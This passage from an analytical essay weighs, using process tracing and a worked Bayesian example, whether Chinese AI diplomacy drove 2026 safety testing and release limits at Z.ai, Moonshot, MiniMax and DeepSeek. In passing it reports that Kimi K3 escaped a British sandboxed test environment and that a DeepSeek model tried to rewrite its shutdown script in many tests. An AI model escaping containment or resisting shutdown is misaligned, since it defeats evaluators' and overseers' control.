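Some Chinese scholars want rules based more directly on danger. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May that basic open-source technology should need only a filing, frontier technology should undergo a security assessment, and technology central to national security should generally stay closed. Huang Li, another scholar, would bar developers from publishing the weights of any model that could help make biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. That rule would have prevented Z.ai from publishing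 GLM-5.3's weights.

Cheung and Wang think the government is moving towards such a tiered system, although it was not yet law when they wrote in August. They mention the Initiative, but in connection with its promise to help developing countries with AI, which they see as one of Beijing's reasons for letting companies give their models away.

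## Whether diplomacy caused the testing

No Chinese developer is publicly known to have cited the Initiative, or any of the texts that followed it, as its reason for testing a model, publishing a result or delaying a release. Companies seldom explain such decisions in full, so their silence proves little. The evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that diplomacy influenced the wording of pledges and the dates on which institutions presented their work, but had much less influence on which dangers companies tested for. Worry about what the models could do seems to explain the changed releases better.

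### How process tracing weighs evidence

Process tracing relies on two main kinds of evidence, which the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997).

A hoop test checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. If diplomacy led a company to run a safety test, the company must have decided to run it after it could have known about the diplomacy. The Action Plan fails this hoop test as an explanation of Shanghai AI Lab's 2025 study, because the laboratory had finished the study before the plan was released. Passing a hoop test proves little. Every Chinese safety measure of 2026 came after the Initiative, but that timing does not show that the Initiative caused any of them.

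A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be surprising if the explanation were false. An email in which a Moonshot manager orders a biology test so that the company has something to present at WAIC would be a smoking gun. If nobody finds such an email, diplomacy may still have mattered, since companies don't publish their internal mail. David Collier explains in *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) that failing a hoop test eliminates an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports it, while passing a hoop test or failing a smoking-gun test changes much less.

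Most of the evidence about Chinese testing is weaker than either kind. A safety department that appears three months after a speech by Xi fits a diplomatic explanation, but it fits several others about as well. Such evidence supports one explanation only to the extent that it fits that explanation better than the others.

### The case for diplomacy

Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives the best reason to expect diplomacy to affect testing, in DigiChina's collection of comments on Xi's July speech. Lu writes that while Chinese models lagged, Chinese decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, China cannot credibly lead on AI without engaging with safety concerns that other countries share. Lu mentions the more than 200 prominent researchers and former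 heads of state who called for binding red lines in 2025. China's leaders have a growing incentive to show that they share such people's concerns, particularly in markets where Chinese and American companies compete for users.

This explains why Xi would talk about safety, but it explains testing only if someone, such as an official preparing for a summit, then asks developers for results. Lu leaves open whether the words will lead to action. In Lu's account, rising capability also matters a great deal, because Beijing's tone changed when China's models became good.

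Schaefer's forecast of more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can release has held up fairly well since July. CAC's third framework, the draft export controls and the safety standards that AiSeek describes officials preparing in November all point towards tighter regulation. No rule yet requires a catastrophic-risk test, and even if one follows, that would not show that the speech caused it. Schaefer also notes that releasing open-source models becomes riskier as they grow more powerful, which would push regulators in the same direction even without the speech.

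A third argument rests on how long Chinese officials have been warning about AI's risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, collected their statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). In July 2023, three months before the Initiative, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI needed stronger evaluation over its whole life cycle so that people could "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless AI competition to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

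MIRI collected these statements to show that China is willing to work with other governments. The Chinese government has repeated this message for three years, through officials of this rank, so it probably means something by it. But the statements are nearly all speeches, interviews and agreements, and none is evidence that a developer did anything. Because the memo was about promising signals, MIRI also had no reason to include discouraging ones.

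The argument is strongest for a company that depends on the state's goodwill. In his part of a joint report on the 2026 conference, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. He attributes its valuation to its standing as a national champion and to expected state support. Such a company could gain a lot by matching the image that China's leaders present abroad, even if nobody orders it to.

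### The case against

Graylin's conversations in Shanghai also provide the best evidence for the other side. He found that Chinese frontier laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome. He also heard that regulators cared mainly about controlling information, and he found comparatively little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse.

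If that is right, a diplomatic text that creates no rule gives a laboratory nothing to comply with. This would explain why Chinese developers published many content tests and few of any other kind. Such a text could very quickly influence laboratories if CAC ever turned it into a filing requirement, because they would then comply.

Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip restrictions make safety worse because laboratories short of computing power are more likely to be less thorough about it. This argument suits people who want the restrictions lifted, but thorough testing does use computing power that a company could use for training.

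Graylin's account describes the situation in July, before Z.ai, Moonshot, ByteDance and DeepSeek took their most notable steps. Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data when no rule required it, so it probably cared about more than compliance. Paul Triolo thought that Chinese ideas about AI safety had changed a great deal since 2025.

Another objection is that the officials who matter put development first. In the same report, Kristy Loke recalls that the State Council told regulators, alongside China's 2023 rules on generative AI, to issue narrow prohibitions and avoid deterring innovation. According to Graylin, local leaders provide companies with offices, some computing power and introductions, and have to show results on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability. Testing whether a model helps users with pathogens does little for jobs, growth or innovation.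 Lu agrees that China so far imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

### Rival explanations and the traces they would leave

At least six other explanations could account for the testing:

| Explanation | Expected traces | Fit with the record |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic security and content rules | Tests follow the filing system's categories; officials see the results and the public does not | Good for content tests, poor for weapons and loss of control |
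| Models became dangerous enough to worry their makers | Tests begin after a jump in ability, concentrate on hacking, and appear at companies with and without pledges | Good for the release decisions of 2026 |
| Imitation of Western laboratories and the Seoul process | Borrowed terms, thresholds and staged access | Good for pledges and for DeepSeek's new policy |
| Chinese scientists' own concern | Warnings that predate the Initiative; tests of loss of control at institutes the scientists lead | Good for public institutes, poor for companies |
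| Foreign customers and revenue | English-language results aimed at buyers; more disclosure from companies that sell more abroad | Poor so far |
| US–China talks | Activity before each round; a focus on dangers both governments discuss | Possible, but hard to separate from the rest |

China's domestic security concerns extend beyond censorship. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote on 13 September that American models such as Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. That fear gives China more reason to strengthen its own defences than to check whether a Chinese model could help someone attack a hospital abroad. Ma reports that MiniMax will provide the capabilities it withheld from the public version of M4 to a few compliant research institutions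 inside China. This arrangement fits a concern for national security better than a wish to reassure foreigners.

Rising capability best explains the pattern of 2026. MiniMax found that M4 could break modern encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks, and Z.ai was surprised by its own model's progress in hacking. In August, according to AsiaOne, Kimi K3 got around the sealed environment where Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. Two months later, Moonshot announced that it had limited the hacking ability of its next model.

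But if capability alone explained the testing, we would expect developers to test for biological risks too, since Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out concerning biological and chemical abilities in most of the models it studied in 2025. The developers have published almost nothing on that subject. Hacking ability is easier to measure and helps sell products to security teams, so companies learn about it in the ordinary course of business. To learn whether a chatbot can train a novice to grow a pathogen, they would have to test for it deliberately.

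It is hard to tell whether Chinese companies tested their models because they were imitating Western laboratories or because AI had become more capable, since Western laboratories were reacting to the same advances. Copied details are the most useful evidence of imitation. The AIIA's list of what companies should disclose matches the list in the Seoul commitments, and a shared worry about hacking would not explain that match.

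Some Chinese scientists were worried about AI risks well before the diplomacy began. MIRI notes that Zeng Yi signed the call to pause giant AI experiments in March 2023 and a statement on AI risk two months later. That July, he told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Such concerns help explain why his group's test suite covers self-copying and existential risks, but they explain less about testing at Alibaba or Tencent, which these scientists do not run.

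Graylin found that foreign demand had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories, so revenue from abroad should matter to them. But that demand grew while developers published safety results for only a few percent of their models, so most buyers evidently did not insist on such results. Some customers prefer fewer guardrails, as Hugging Face did after its break-in.

### The US–China talks of 2026

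The talks with the United States are also diplomacy, but they differ from the Initiative and the Action Plan, which are China's own proposals. If the talks led companies to test, international politics would have changed safety practice with little contribution from those proposals.

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and produced no joint statement. China's foreign ministry led its delegation, with CAC and the NDRC in supporting roles, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Later that year the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risk then stopped until May 2026, when Donald Trump visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to start a new dialogue.

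The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the dialogue to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, while the official Chinese announcement gave no details of its purpose. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had urged both countries to "check brakes before setting off", according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails while competing.

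Progress after that was slow:

- **September:** The two sides held their first AI dialogue within their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit that month they agreed on a channel for AI incidents and another round of talks in November, as reported in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) judged that the summit brought no major breakthroughs.
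- **10 November:** Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).
- **17 November:** The next round was still due. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
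- **19 November:** Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and Trump opposed global AI rules, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. They agreed that humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

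Bessent's remark about testing before release was more specific than any clause in China's statements, but it came after Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance had acted. The May agreement came early enough to influence all three. Chinese officials who expected to discuss dangerous models with Washington had a reason to find out what Chinese models could do. But the commerce ministry's July meeting with Zhipu and ByteDance was apparently about foreign access to those models.

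The talks could also encourage testing by giving China a reason to develop its own methods, since a country with its own tests can more easily refuse another country's. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University listed model evaluation and red-teaming among the subjects on which the two countries could exchange information, but warned that China would not accept frameworks that the United States had defined alone.

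There are two reasons to doubt that the talks did much to cause the testing. First, the Asia Society analysts argue that agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models and follow through. Second, alarm about Mythos probably contributed to both the talks and the testing. In that case, the two would have appeared together even if neither had influenced the other.

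### Diplomacy that borrowed from domestic practice

Domestic practice also influenced diplomacy. China's 2023 rules on generative AI provided for supervision by category and level (分类分级). Two months after the rules took effect, the Initiative called for "tiered and category-based management", using the same Chinese characters.

The timing was similar for loss of control. In its September 2024 framework, TC260 wrote that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added preventing loss of control as a principle. Xi's warning came in July 2026, almost two years after the first framework. China's guidelines on AI agents also came before its diplomacy on them.

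A company whose safety policy matches the Initiative may therefore just be following domestic rules. But influence probably went in both directions, since TC260 said it wrote its first framework to implement the Initiative.

Company decisions can also serve diplomacy. Ma's article in the state-run Global Times presents the restrictions at MiniMax and DeepSeek as a sign that Chinese companies are responsible. According to the article, the companies acted because of technical findings and the risks of more powerful models, but a foreign reader could easily conclude that China's international commitments had produced the restrictions.

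### DeepSeek's risk policy as a test case

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on "systemic risk". It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Before releasing a model's weights, DeepSeek must test the model in all four areas without the filters that protect its online service. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains how the company then sorts models in each area:

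| Tier | Ability in that area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Extra analysis against red lines, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well short of the red line |

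A developer that followed this policy would reach the third of the five levels of practice with every new model, and the fifth whenever it held one back. DeepSeek has not promised to publish each result. The tiers also move up whenever rival models improve, a weakness they share with Moonshot's aim for Kimi.

Some evidence supports a diplomatic explanation. DeepSeek published the policy less than five months after Xi's speech. It also took red-line categories from the framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The first version of that framework came out at the 2025 World AI Conference, so this borrowing is the clearest link between the conference and a company's own rules.

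Other evidence suggests that something besides diplomacy prompted the testing. DeepSeek's stated reason, quoted in 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), is that models have become much more capable and that research increasingly suggests they could do systemic harm. Its choice of risks resembles that of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025), which also uses the term "systemic risk" and lists almost the same four dangers. The similarity does not prove that DeepSeek wrote the policy with European regulators in mind, but neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan contains that list.

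ChinaTechNews reports that about a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12 percent with them. A week is too short to design such a policy, but the finding may have prompted DeepSeek to publish it when it did.

### Judging each outcome separately

The wording of the AIIA pledge is the best evidence of diplomacy's influence, but the Initiative shaped the pledge's introduction more than its duties, which mostly resemble the Seoul text.

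The World AI Conference clearly influences when institutions present their work, but it is much less clear that diplomacy made companies test sooner. Four developers took notable steps between August and December 2026. That timing fits Xi's speech, the talks with Washington and the rapid improvement in AI models' hacking ability about equally well. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights ten days after the speech, which is evidence against the speech having a quick effect.

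Diplomacy explains very little about which risks the developers chose to test. Their most serious tests concern hacking, where their models improved most visibly, and the debate about Mythos had made that danger familiar before the 2026 Chair's Statement mentioned critical infrastructure.

If a wish to look responsible abroad were driving safety practice, it should have the most effect on what developers publish, because private tests don't impress foreign governments. But developers rarely publish safety results by launch day, as the count in China Economic Review shows, and DeepSeek published its fullest results because referees asked about safety. This is strong evidence against the diplomatic explanation, though not quite enough to rule it out. Diplomacy may have encouraged companies to publish policies and principles, which are easier to publish than test results and less likely to embarrass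 anyone.

Worry about hacking is enough to explain why Z.ai and Moonshot delayed or limited their releases. Pressure from officials may also have contributed, especially at Z.ai, whose staff had met with the commerce ministry a month earlier.

### A worked example with odds

Bayes' rule can combine clues that are each too weak to decide the matter. Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman describe how in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), and they caution that precise numbers are hard to justify for this sort of evidence. The numbers below are illustrative.

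The hypothesis is that without China's statements on AI governance since 2023, DeepSeek's policy would have come later, in weaker form or not at all. The alternative is that DeepSeek would have published much the same policy at the same time. Suppose that, before looking at the details, the odds that the hypothesis is true are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. That is fairly low because there are many other explanations for the policy, but it is not lower because DeepSeek has ties to the state.

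Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 favours diplomacy. Multiplying the odds by each ratio in turn gives the new odds:

| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| The policy came out within five months of Xi's speech | 1.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
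| It uses red lines from a framework launched at the World AI Conference | 2 | 0.75 | 43% |
| DeepSeek gave rising capability as its reason | 0.5 | 0.375 | 27% |
| The four risks match a European list, not a Chinese diplomatic text | 0.5 | 0.19 | 16% |

The clues roughly cancel out, leaving the probability slightly below where it started. The calculation assumes that each ratio is already adjusted for the clues above it. For example, if companies that publish policies in the second half of a year also tend to cite that year's popular frameworks, the ratio of 2 is too high.

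The ratio for DeepSeek's stated reason is the most debatable. If Chinese companies always explain safety policies in technical terms, whatever their real motives, the stated reason is not evidence either way, so its ratio is 1 and the final probability rises to 27 percent. If a company acting on the leadership's wishes would nearly always say so, because giving the credit is easy and pleases officials, the ratio might be 0.1 and the probability would fall to about 4 percent.

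Direct evidence, such as an internal DeepSeek document showing that managers wanted the policy ready for a summit, would change the probability far more than any of these adjustments. If such a document were 20 times as likely when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, finding one would raise the probability from 16 to 79 percent.
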